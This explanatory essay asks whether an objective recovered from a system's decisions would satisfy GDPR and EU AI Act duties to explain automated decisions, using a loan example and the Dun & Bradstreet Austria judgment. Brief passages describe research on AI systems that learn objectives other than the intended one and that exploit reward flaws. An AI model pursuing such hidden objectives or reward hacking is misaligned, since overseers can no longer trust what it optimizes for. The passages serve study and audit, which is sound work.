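# Would a recovered objective function satisfy legal duties to explain automated decisions?

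## Automated decisions, objective functions and the duty to explain

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. For example, software may turn down a loan application, choose which courier gets the next delivery, or cut off a public benefit. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that fully automated decisions are relatively rare in practice. Most decision tools only produce a recommendation, which a loan officer or an official can follow or ignore. The difference affects people's rights because some duties to explain apply only to fully automated decisions.

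Duties to explain automated decisions come from several bodies of law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, discussed in *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), covers certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which are those under the Act's strictest product rules. It gives the people affected a right to an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". US credit raters must name up to four key factors that hurt a consumer's score, according to *Extracting Incentives From Black-Box Decisions* (Shavit and Moses, 2019). EU rules on platform work entitle couriers, drivers and others who find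 work through an app to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Administrative law requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, whether or not those decisions are automated.

What counts as an explanation is less clear. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) raised the question in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, before the GDPR applied. Ten years later, Tajouri and colleagues find no definition of "explanation" in either the GDPR or the AI Act.

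Most proposed explanations of automated decisions describe the inputs, stating which facts about the applicant counted or which change would have turned a refusal into an approval. An explanation could also state the system's objective, meaning what the system optimizes for and how much weight it gives to competing aims. A lender's aims are to earn money on loans and to avoid losing it on people who do not repay. When the objective can't be read directly from the system, there are methods for inferring it from the system's decisions. Whether an inferred objective would satisfy the legal duties depends on what the laws require and what the methods can deliver. A small example helps explain both.

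### A refused loan

A lender earns 600 euros on each loan it approves. Its system predicts an applicant's chance of default, p, from two facts:

p = 0.12 + 0.05 × late payments − 0.01 × years in current job

The system then multiplies p by W, the weight in euros it puts on a default, and refuses the loan when the result exceeds 600. The lender's true W is 4,500. Two people apply for loans.

| Applicant | Late payments | Years in job | p | W × p | Result |
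|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms K | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 900 | Refused |
| Mr L | 1 | 7 | 0.10 | 450 | Approved |

The rule follows from assigning a value to each outcome. A refusal is worth 0, a repaid loan 600, and a loan that ends in default 600 − W, or −3,900. Approving someone with a chance of default p is therefore worth 600 − W × p on average, and the system approves if this is at least zero. The average is −300 for Ms K and +150 for Mr L. The system refuses anyone whose p is above 600 / 4,500, or about 13.3 per cent.

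Tajouri and colleagues also use a credit example, in which the lender rejects an application once the predicted chance of default passes a threshold. They note that an applicant who hears only about a threshold may not understand who set it or why they chose that value. Ms K's lender derives its 13.3 per cent threshold from W, a judgement about how bad a default is compared with a missed sale. A lender with a W of 2,500 would set the threshold at 24 per cent and approve Ms K on the same facts. Her refusal therefore depends on both the system's estimate of her risk and the weight it puts on that risk.

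The vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe it as a loop. The system observes a state (here, the late payments and the years in the job), selects an action (approve or refuse) and receives a reward, a number that is higher for results the designers prefer. The policy is the rule by which the system picks an action in each state. An objective function gives each outcome a number, which the system tries to make as large as possible. In reinforcement learning, it is built from the reward function, usually as the expected total reward over time. Usually, the designer of the task sets the reward and the algorithm then learns a policy that maximises it (Puiutta and Veith, 2020, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

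The loan example is simplified to one step, so each application stands alone. Gazi and colleagues call this kind of problem, where the action affects the reward but not the next state, a "contextual bandit". A real lender may deal with the same customer for years. Approving a loan creates a repayment record that changes the next application, and the lender can raise or cut a credit limit along the way. The example also credits the lender with its 600 euros even on loans that go bad, and it takes the formula for p as given.

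### Specified and recovered objectives

The specified objective is the one the designers wrote down or trained for. In the example it is easy to find because the lender chose the figure of 4,500. A recovered objective is inferred from what the system does, and it may differ from the specified one. For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, the methods are called inverse reinforcement learning. For single decisions like the loan, inverse optimization is a closer fit. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) describes it as a method that takes decisions as inputs and looks for the objective or constraints that would make them optimal or nearly optimal. In the lender's case, the method would infer W from a set of approvals and refusals.

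In the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use for which a company offers it, which differs from both kinds of objective. For example, the intended purpose "assessing applicants for consumer credit" is compatible with any value of W.

Nobody needs to infer W if the lender has it on file, but often the lender did not build the system. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes the figure in its title from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Only 24 per cent of firms said that they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the vendor's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey. The figures are self-reported by about 100 firms and cover AI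 in finance generally rather than lending. Still, they suggest that many firms could not state the objective of an important system without asking someone else. In the AI Act's terms, the vendor is the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the lender is the deployer, which uses it professionally. A deployer that can infer the objective from the decisions has at least some check on what the provider tells it.

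Even the provider may not know, because developers train most modern systems rather than writing them line by line. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, put it simply: developers specify an objective function and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm sets the parameters. A credit model that came out of such a process may contain no number that anyone could point to as W. Training can also settle matters that nobody considered. Shavit and Moses give the case of families in distress, who are more likely to use food aid or public housing and, separately, more likely to default. A model that learns to predict creditworthiness would pick up the correlation, and parents might then avoid aid they need for fear of losing a loan. (In the terms of the example, that problem lies in p. Knowing W would not reveal it.)

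The person asking may also be outside the company. Goodman and Flaxman list deliberate concealment by corporations and other institutions among the obstacles to transparency, and Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, note that some systems are opaque only because their developers claim them as trade secrets. An auditor may be able to submit test applications and see the answers without seeing the model. Similarly, *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) notes that analysts who study expert decision makers often have only the final decisions, without the rationale. Ms K has even less information because she knows only the decision in her own case.

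Finally, a system may pursue something other than what its designers specified. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Only a maze with blue doors would show which of the two the system had learned. Reading the specified objective would not help, because it mentions only doors. Researchers have begun trying to recover learned objectives from language models. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objective a model learned from training on human feedback, and searches the result for signs that the model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward.

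Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. They say that arguably everything has one, including a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap. Whether a system searches for high-scoring options depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone. If a programmer had typed in the 13.3 per cent cut-off directly, with no W in the code, the system would refuse and approve the same people. An analyst could still report a W of 4,500, and that number would predict every decision but correspond to nothing inside the system.

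### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Tajouri and colleagues distinguish between explaining a decision, which means giving an account of what actually produced it, and justifying it, which means showing why it is acceptable with reasons that the affected person can find reasonable. In their example, a lender explains a refusal by telling the applicant that her income is below the level required to cover the instalments. If she asks why the level is set there, the lender justifies it by citing a credit policy meant to keep people from taking on financial risk they cannot bear. An applicant may reject that justification even if she believes the explanation.

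Writers draw this distinction differently. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, while Schmude et al. (2025) divide explainability into a descriptive kind, about technical workings, and a normative kind, about norms and reasons. Courts have also separated explanation from justification. Brandes reports that the EU's Court of Justice regards a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. A public body can therefore make a decision that is lawful in substance and still breach its duty to give reasons.

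Babic and colleagues argue that attention should shift entirely from explanation to justification. They borrow from philosophy the distinction between motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, and normative reasons, which make the act right. They argue that a real explanation would need motivating reasons, which the popular after-the-fact methods cannot supply. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. In one of their examples, a simple, fully transparent system for allocating donor organs marks patients down for driving a red sports car, and understanding the system would make people trust it less. The example shows that an explanation is not enough to make a decision acceptable. It is less useful to a lender that owes Ms K an explanation, because showing that refusals are fair overall does not obviously explain what produced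 hers.

Justifications can also mislead. Tajouri and colleagues describe an employer whose software rejects everyone who lives outside an affluent neighbourhood. The employer says it wants to support the local economy, but the address rule may serve to exclude poorer applicants or ethnic minorities. If so, the employer's statement lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision. US administrative law has a related safeguard. Courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and Brandes quotes the Supreme Court's term for reasons given later, "post hoc rationalization".

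A reader could easily mistake a statement of the objective for a defence of the decision. "The system weighs a default at 4,500 euros" is a claim about what produced the refusal, so it is an explanation and can be true or false. It does not by itself establish whether 4,500 euros is a fair figure.

### One result or the whole system

Explanations also differ in scope. Puiutta and Veith use the standard terms, in which a global explanation covers the behaviour of the entire model and a local one covers a specific decision. In the loan example, W applies to the whole system because it is the same for every applicant, while the p of 0.20 applies only to Ms K. A statement that holds for one applicant may not hold for another. Babic and colleagues compare the problem to laying a straight line against a curve, where the line can match the curve at one point but not everywhere.

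*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that the information needed to justify using a model on a whole population could be very different from what an individual needs to understand a decision and do something about it. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender is too cautious with everyone would ask about W. It is harder to say what Ms K would ask, or what she could do with the answer.

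The lender could give her any of three explanations. A feature attribution would divide her result among the inputs, showing how much her late payments and her short time in the job each counted. A counterfactual explanation would describe a change that would have got her the loan. A goal-level explanation would show that the system sets 600 euros of earnings against a default that it weighs at 4,500, and that at her level of risk the default counts for more. The lender could give her all three without saying anything false, so the question is which of them it owes her.

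## What the GDPR requires a company to explain

If Ms K's lender operates in the EU, the answer depends largely on the GDPR. Several of its articles and one recital deal with automated decisions. A recital is a numbered paragraph in a law's preamble that guides how courts read the law but creates no duties by itself. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these passages together established a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they do, in a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

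### How the provisions fit together

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender would usually rely on the contract or on consent.

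Article 22 contains no duty to explain. Articles 13, 14 and 15 each require the controller to tell people that automated decision-making is taking place, to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to tell them its significance and envisaged consequences for them. The provisions, which the Court of Justice sets out at the start of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), divide the duties as follows.

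| Provision | When it applies | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | The controller collects data from the person | Information about the logic, without the person having to ask |
| Article 14(2)(g) | The controller gets the data from another source | The same |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks for access | The same, on request, including after a decision |
| Article 22(3) | The decision relies on a contract or on consent | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a right to contest the decision |
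| Recital 71 | Courts interpret the articles | A list of safeguards that includes "an explanation of the decision reached" |

Ms K would probably use Article 15, because she wants to know about a refusal that has already happened. Article 12 requires the answer to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

The last two rows of the table differ on whether a person is owed an explanation. Recital 71 lists human intervention, the chance to express a view, an explanation of the decision, and the right to challenge it. Article 22(3), which is binding, lists all of these except the explanation.

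### The dispute over a right to explanation

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi based their case on that omission in their 2017 article *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They argued that the legislators had left the right to an explanation out of the binding text and that a recital could not restore it. Articles 13 and 14 apply before a decision is made, so the information they require can only describe how a system works in general. Because Article 15 uses the same words, Wachter and her colleagues interpreted it the same way.

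Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, and that it should at least help them exercise their other rights, such as contesting the decision. On their reading, Ms K's lender would have to tell her enough to contest the refusal, whereas on the narrower reading a general description of its scoring system would suffice.

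### When a score is itself a decision

The duty to give information about the logic applies "at least" to the fully automated decisions that Article 22 covers. This duty is hard to apply in lending, where a credit agency often calculates a score and a lender decides what to do with it. The agency could say that it doesn't make lending decisions, and the lender could say that it cannot explain a score it bought.

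The Court of Justice ruled on credit scoring in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that an agency's automated calculation of the probability that a person will meet future payments is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. This summary of the ruling comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), an Advocate General's opinion advising the Court on a later case.

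Suppose an agency had calculated Ms K's 20 per cent chance of default and sold the figure to her lender. If a loan officer then refused her a loan mainly because of that figure, the agency would have made an automated decision about her, even though a human issued the refusal. She could ask the agency for information about the logic involved.

Under the ruling, the agency could owe her an explanation without knowing the objective the lender used to turn her score into a refusal. In this version of the example, the agency knows how it arrived at 0.20 but has never seen W, the weight of 4,500 euros that the lender gives a default. The agency's own aim, presumably to predict defaults accurately, is the same for everyone it scores and would tell her very little.

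### The ten-euro phone contract

The Austrian case began when a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a woman known in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in producing her score. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The court held that the company had breached Article 15(1)(h),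 or had at least failed to give adequate reasons for withholding the information.

The ruling was final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her application, saying the company had already met its duty. CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to decide what information the company should hand over.

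According to the information CK had received, including her score, her credit standing was very good. But the phone operator had acted on a profile that rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information she had received was false, which would be a more serious problem than vagueness. It asked what a right to information would be worth if controllers could satisfy it with false information.

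The court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of minimum disclosures. Applied to Ms K's loan, the list would look like this.

| What the expert asked for | What Ms K would receive |
|---|---|
| The personal data used to form each factor | Two late payments, two years in her current job |
| The mathematical formula behind the score | p = 0.12 + 0.05 × late payments − 0.01 × years in current job |
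| The value the person received for each factor | +0.10 for the late payments, −0.02 for the job |
| The intervals within which different data get the same value | None, because every late payment and every year changes p |

Ms K could use this to recalculate her own score, but she would not learn the 4,500-euro figure unless the court interpreted "the formula" to include the step from the score to the refusal.

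The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that the company had used the rule it described. Dun & Bradstreet would therefore have to supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Richard de la Tour says the request covered at least 25 comparable cases, with names. Such a list would show whether people with similar data had received similar scores, but it would also expose the finances of at least 25 other people.

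In February 2022 the Vienna court referred a long set of questions to the Court of Justice, which paused the case until it had decided SCHUFA. The SCHUFA ruling established who makes the decision but not what an explanation has to contain, so the Vienna court did not withdraw its questions.

### What the Court decided

The Court of Justice started with the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", which varies between language versions of the GDPR. The information must be useful in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, relevant in the Romanian, and significant in the Spanish and Polish. The English and German words can mean both easy to understand and worth having. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation should satisfy all of them.

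The Court took a similar approach to "logic" in paragraph 42, finding that the term could cover "a wide range of 'logics'". The Czech version of the GDPR uses a word that translates as "procedure", and the Polish version uses one that translates as "principles". The Court combined the two into "procedure and principles", a phrase it uses throughout the rest of the judgment. If an objective counts as a principle of the system, the Polish wording is the best textual support for an explanation by objective.

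In paragraphs 55 to 58, the Court said that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to express a view on the decision and to contest it. People who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly do either. From this and from recital 71, the Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation has to cover both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for that person. The Court therefore rejected the narrower reading from 2017, under which a general description of the system would have been enough. A person can demand an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile.

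The Court then said that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's list had centred on the formula, which the expert thought CK had to see to understand her profile. The Court preferred guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities had adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, controllers should find simple ways to tell people about "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in reaching the decision, but do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The explanation must still let the person understand which of their personal data the system used. A controller is not excused from this duty because its system is complicated.

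Paragraph 62 gives the only concrete example of an adequate explanation. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Ms K's lender, for example, might tell her that it would have approved her with no late payments but not with one. The Court said only that the Vienna court "could" accept such an explanation, "inter alia", and did not say that every controller has to provide one.

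Finally, the Court addressed the mismatch in CK's file. If the Vienna court established that the profile used against her differed from the result she had been given, the reasons for the difference would be part of the "logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had reached the actual result (paragraph 65). "Equal weighting" might accurately describe some calculation, but it would not explain her refusal if a different calculation had produced it.

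The Vienna court had also asked whether a person must receive enough information to verify the explanation for themselves. The Court required the controller to describe what it "actually applied", but it did not say that CK must get the means to test that description. It noted that people can use the general right of access in Article 15 to see the underlying personal data and check that they are correct. CK therefore has a right to a true explanation but limited ways to check, on her own, whether the one she receives is true.

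### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence had been secrecy, and Austrian law largely supported this defence. Austria's data protection act generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. Richard de la Tour records that the country's Supreme Court and most Austrian legal writers regarded a profiling algorithm as a trade secret.

The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion of this kind. Recital 63 includes trade secrets among the limits on the right of access, but under the same recital those limits should not result in a refusal to provide all information. Under paragraphs 74 to 76 of the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court, not the company,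 then weighs the interests in each case and decides whether the person may see all or only part of it.

A lender might well claim W as a trade secret. EU law protects information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The 4,500 euro figure could meet all three conditions, since a competitor who knew it could target applicants the lender narrowly refuses. After the 2025 judgment, however, if the figure formed part of the explanation owed to Ms K, the lender could not simply refuse to discuss it with her. It would have to give the figure to a regulator or a judge, who would decide whether she should receive it.

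The procedure also partly solves the problem of verification. A regulator who sees the full calculation can compare it with what the company told the applicant, which CK could not do. But the Vienna court had pointed out when it referred its questions that if only the authority sees the details, the person may be unable to judge whether the explanation makes sense or to contest the decision effectively. The procedure also depends on the controller having the information. A lender that bought its scoring system from a vendor can pass on only what the vendor disclosed.

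### A checklist from the judgment

The judgment does not contain a list of requirements, but its paragraphs yield five.

| Requirement | Paragraphs | An explanation that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| It describes the principles actually applied | 58, 65, 66 | "Equal weighting", if the system weighted the data differently |
| It shows which personal data the system used, and how | 58, 61 | A general account of credit scoring that mentions none of the applicant's data |
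| It is concise and intelligible | 58, 61 | A technical report, however accurate |
| It is more than a bare formula | 59 | The equation for p, sent without comment |
| It gives the person enough to contest the decision | 55–57 | "Your application did not meet our criteria" |

One short letter could meet all five for a system as simple as the one Ms K's lender uses. It would list her two late payments and her two years in the job, how much each changed her estimated risk, and the level of risk above which the lender refuses.

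A model that draws on hundreds of inputs whose effects depend on one another may have no description that is both short and exactly right. The Court held that a controller cannot meet its duty by handing over the full calculation, and cannot escape it by pleading complexity, so some simplification must be lawful. The Court did not say how much a controller may simplify before its account stops describing the principles "actually applied". This matters for any method that infers an explanation from the outside.

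### Where an objective would fit

Several passages would help a lender that wanted to explain a refusal by citing its objective. The phrase "a wide range of 'logics'" leaves room for an account in terms of aims. The word "principles" suits a rule such as "we count a default as 4,500 euros and a loan as worth 600" at least as well as it suits a list of coefficients. The guidelines that the Court cites mention the "rationale" for a decision, which in ordinary English is close to its purpose, and the Court also refers to people's need to understand the "reasons" behind a decision. An objective is also short. The lender's takes one sentence, and it would be no longer if the model for p had a thousand inputs.

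Other passages are less favourable. The Court always connects procedure and principles to the use of the person's data, and paragraph 61 requires that the person can understand which data were used. The lender's objective does not refer to personal data and is the same for every applicant. The guidelines also let the controller give the rationale "or" the criteria, so a company that gives the criteria may never have to mention its aims. The one kind of explanation that the Court said could be sufficient is about changes in the applicant's data.

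In the judgment, the Court repeatedly describes automated processing as using personal data "with a view to obtaining a specific result". Its example of a result is a credit profile, so the phrase refers to the output for one person rather than the system's objective.

The words "actually applied" pose a particular difficulty for a recovered objective. If a programmer had typed in the 13.3 per cent cut-off directly, a recovered W of 4,500 euros would still fit every decision, but the lender would have applied a cut-off and not a weight. A statement about the weight would then describe a principle "actually applied" only if those words refer to the pattern in the system's decisions rather than the steps inside it. The Court did not have to choose between these readings in CK's case, because she complained that the explanation did not fit even the result, and such an explanation would have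 failed on either reading.

### The Digital Omnibus and the future of Article 22

The EU is now renegotiating parts of the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have rewritten Article 22 to state when companies may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have settled an argument about the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract, by allowing a decision to count as necessary even if a human could have taken it. It is currently debatable whether a fully automated decision is necessary for Ms K's loan contract, because a loan officer could easily assess her two facts by hand.

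The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, first removed this amendment and then restored part of it. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed its removal from a first compromise text in March. By 17 April it had returned in a milder form, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The new version kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions, left the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged, and moved the clarification about contracts to a recital. A revised text of 21 May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again starts from the person's right and keeps human intervention, the chance to express a view, and the right to contest the decision.

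The May text does not amend Article 15, so the basis for the 2025 judgment would remain. If anything, the duty to explain would apply more often, because a wider contract exception would let companies fully automate more decisions. A change to a neighbouring article could affect someone in Ms K's position. It would let controllers refuse or charge for an access request if they can demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention, such as provoking an infringement to claim compensation. Another change would exempt some businesses with simple customer relationships, such as craftsmen, from providing information under Article 13, but the exemption would not cover companies that make automated decisions.

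The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Two European Parliament committees had published a joint draft in June, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes as largely preserving the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft. The final negotiations cannot begin until Parliament settles its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Companies have to comply with Article 22 as it stands until those negotiations produce a new law.

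## What the EU AI Act requires, and to whom the explanation is owed

The GDPR makes the controller responsible for explaining a decision to the person it affects. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is closer to a product safety law. It divides responsibility between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it, and it entitles different groups to different information. Suppose Ms K's lender bought its system from a vendor. The vendor would owe the lender instructions, and the lender would owe Ms K a notice and an explanation. Only the authorities would be entitled to a document stating what the system optimises for.

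Most of these duties concern the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education and law enforcement. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that systems evaluating people's creditworthiness also count as high-risk. The European Commission publishes the current text of the Act online, including *Article 13*, *Article 26*, *Article 86* and *Annex IV*.

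| Recipient | What they receive | Who owes it | Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Instructions for use | Provider | Article 13 | 2 December 2027 |
| Authorities | Technical documentation | Provider | Article 11, Annex IV | 2 December 2027 |
| The public | Disclosure of AI interactions and AI-made content | Provider or deployer | Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Affected person | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | Deployer | Article 26(11) | 2 December 2027 |
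| Affected person | Explanation of a decision | Deployer | Article 86 | Unclear |

### Objectives in the definition of an AI system

The Act's first definition, in Article 3(1), describes an AI system as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

The Commission explained this phrase in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Explicit objectives are goals that the developer encodes directly, such as minimising a cost function or maximising a cumulative reward. The lender's rule for weighing earnings against defaults would be an explicit objective. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that "may be deduced from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system". They can come from the training data or from the system's interaction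 with its environment.

An implicit objective deduced from a system's behaviour is very close to a recovered objective. The Commission therefore accepts that a system can have an objective nobody wrote down, and that an observer may be able to infer it. The guidelines do not explain how to infer an objective, or what to do if several fit the same behaviour. They are also not binding, and the definition only determines which systems the Act covers, without requiring anyone to disclose an objective.

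The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which depends on the setting and on how people are supposed to use the system there. In its example of a company's virtual assistant, the objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while the intended purpose might be to help a particular department with certain tasks.

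Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. You can therefore find the purpose by reading those documents. But the provider can be wrong about the system's objective, because training may have produced one the provider didn't intend.

A system as simple as the one that refused Ms K might not meet the definition. The Commission's guidelines exclude software that only executes rules written by people. They also exclude systems used to improve or speed up established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", on the grounds that these systems do not go beyond basic data processing. Long-established use is one sign that a system belongs in the second group, and lenders have used logistic regression to score applicants for decades.

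But the Commission also lists supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, among the techniques that make something an AI system, and fitting a regression to past loans is supervised learning. The Commission's detailed examples of excluded optimisation systems come from atmospheric modelling and satellite communications, not credit, and it warns against applying the definition mechanically. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers a regression-based credit score. The GDPR applies to such a score either way, because its duties do not depend on whether the software counts as AI.

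### Instructions for the deployer

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply each system with "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions that state its intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, and known circumstances that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

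Two other items on the list concern explanations. The instructions must describe any technical features that provide information relevant to explaining the system's output, and must give deployers information that helps them interpret it. Both requirements hold only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no explanation features may have little to report under the first.

The system's objective is not on the list, but the list is a minimum, and a deployer may sometimes need the objective to interpret the output. If the vendor's system outputs only "refuse", the lender can't tell whether the applicant is very risky or the system refuses applicants even at low risk. To find out, the lender would need to know W, or at least the 13.3 per cent threshold. If the system instead reports a 20 per cent chance of default and leaves the decision to the lender, the lender can interpret the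 figure without knowing anyone's W.

A lender that doesn't receive W could try to infer it from past decisions. Article 26 would help, since it requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months. But the Act does not require deployers to infer W from these logs, and logs designed for monitoring may not contain all the data needed to infer it.

### What the authorities receive

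The Act refers most clearly to an objective in Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation. Under point 2(b), the provider must describe the system's general logic, its key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". Point 1(a) separately covers the intended purpose, so a provider can't satisfy point 2(b) by repeating that its system assesses applicants for credit.

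The phrase "designed to optimise for" refers to the objective the designers specified. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, a developer could truthfully write that the system was designed to reach doors, even if it had learned to reach red things. Other parts of Annex IV might reveal this mismatch, because they require providers to document their tests, explain why their performance metrics are appropriate, and describe foreseeable unintended outcomes. But point 2(b) does not require providers to identify the objective the system learned, even though the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) covers implicit objectives.

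It is also unclear how precise the description has to be. "The system minimises expected losses from lending" would be accurate for Ms K's lender, but it would not reveal that a default counts for 4,500 euros. Point 2(b) also requires "the relevance of the different parameters", which could be read to include W. It requires decisions about trade-offs to be described too, but only those made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. A trade-off between making loans and avoiding defaults does not obviously qualify.

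The answer also depends on who built which part. If the vendor sells a complete system with W already set, its documentation should describe the objective that W belongs to. If the vendor sells only the estimate of p and the lender chooses W, the vendor could truthfully write that its system is designed to predict defaults accurately, and its documentation would not mention W. A lender that develops the whole system for its own use is both provider and deployer, and has to write the documentation itself.

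The documentation required by Article 11 is for national authorities and for notified bodies, the organisations that check certain products before they go on sale. The article gives neither the deployer nor the affected person a right to it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets smaller companies use a simplified form that the Commission still has to produce.

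The same regulation revised Article 77, which lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation they need for their work. An equality body investigating a lender for discrimination could ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, for the vendor's file. The regulator would have to request it from the vendor if necessary. Ms K could complain to the equality body, but Article 77 would not entitle her to see the body's findings.

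### What the public learns

Article 50 is the Act's main transparency rule for the general public, but it does not require anyone to explain a decision. According to the Commission's guidance on transparent AI-generated content, providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system and add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition, and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. If Ms K had applied through a chatbot, Article 50 would entitle her to know that it was a chatbot, but not why the lender refused her.

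The textbook chapter *Transparency towards Stakeholders* notes that Article 49 also requires high-risk systems to be registered in a public database. The database could help someone find out that a system exists, but it would not explain an individual result.

### What the affected person receives

Ms K's rights under the Act begin with a notice. Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems to inform people when they use those systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under recital 93, the notice should include the system's intended purpose, the type of decisions, and the right to an explanation. Ms K would therefore learn that the lender uses AI to assess credit applications, but not how the system weighs defaults. Employers have a separate duty to inform workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system at work.

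Article 86 goes further. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Several conditions apply:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person.
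- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. It could still apply if a loan officer read the system's recommendation and then refused Ms K. Recital 171, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, is narrower than the article because it refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. A lender might rely on that word to argue that the article does not apply if its officer had treated the score as one consideration among many.

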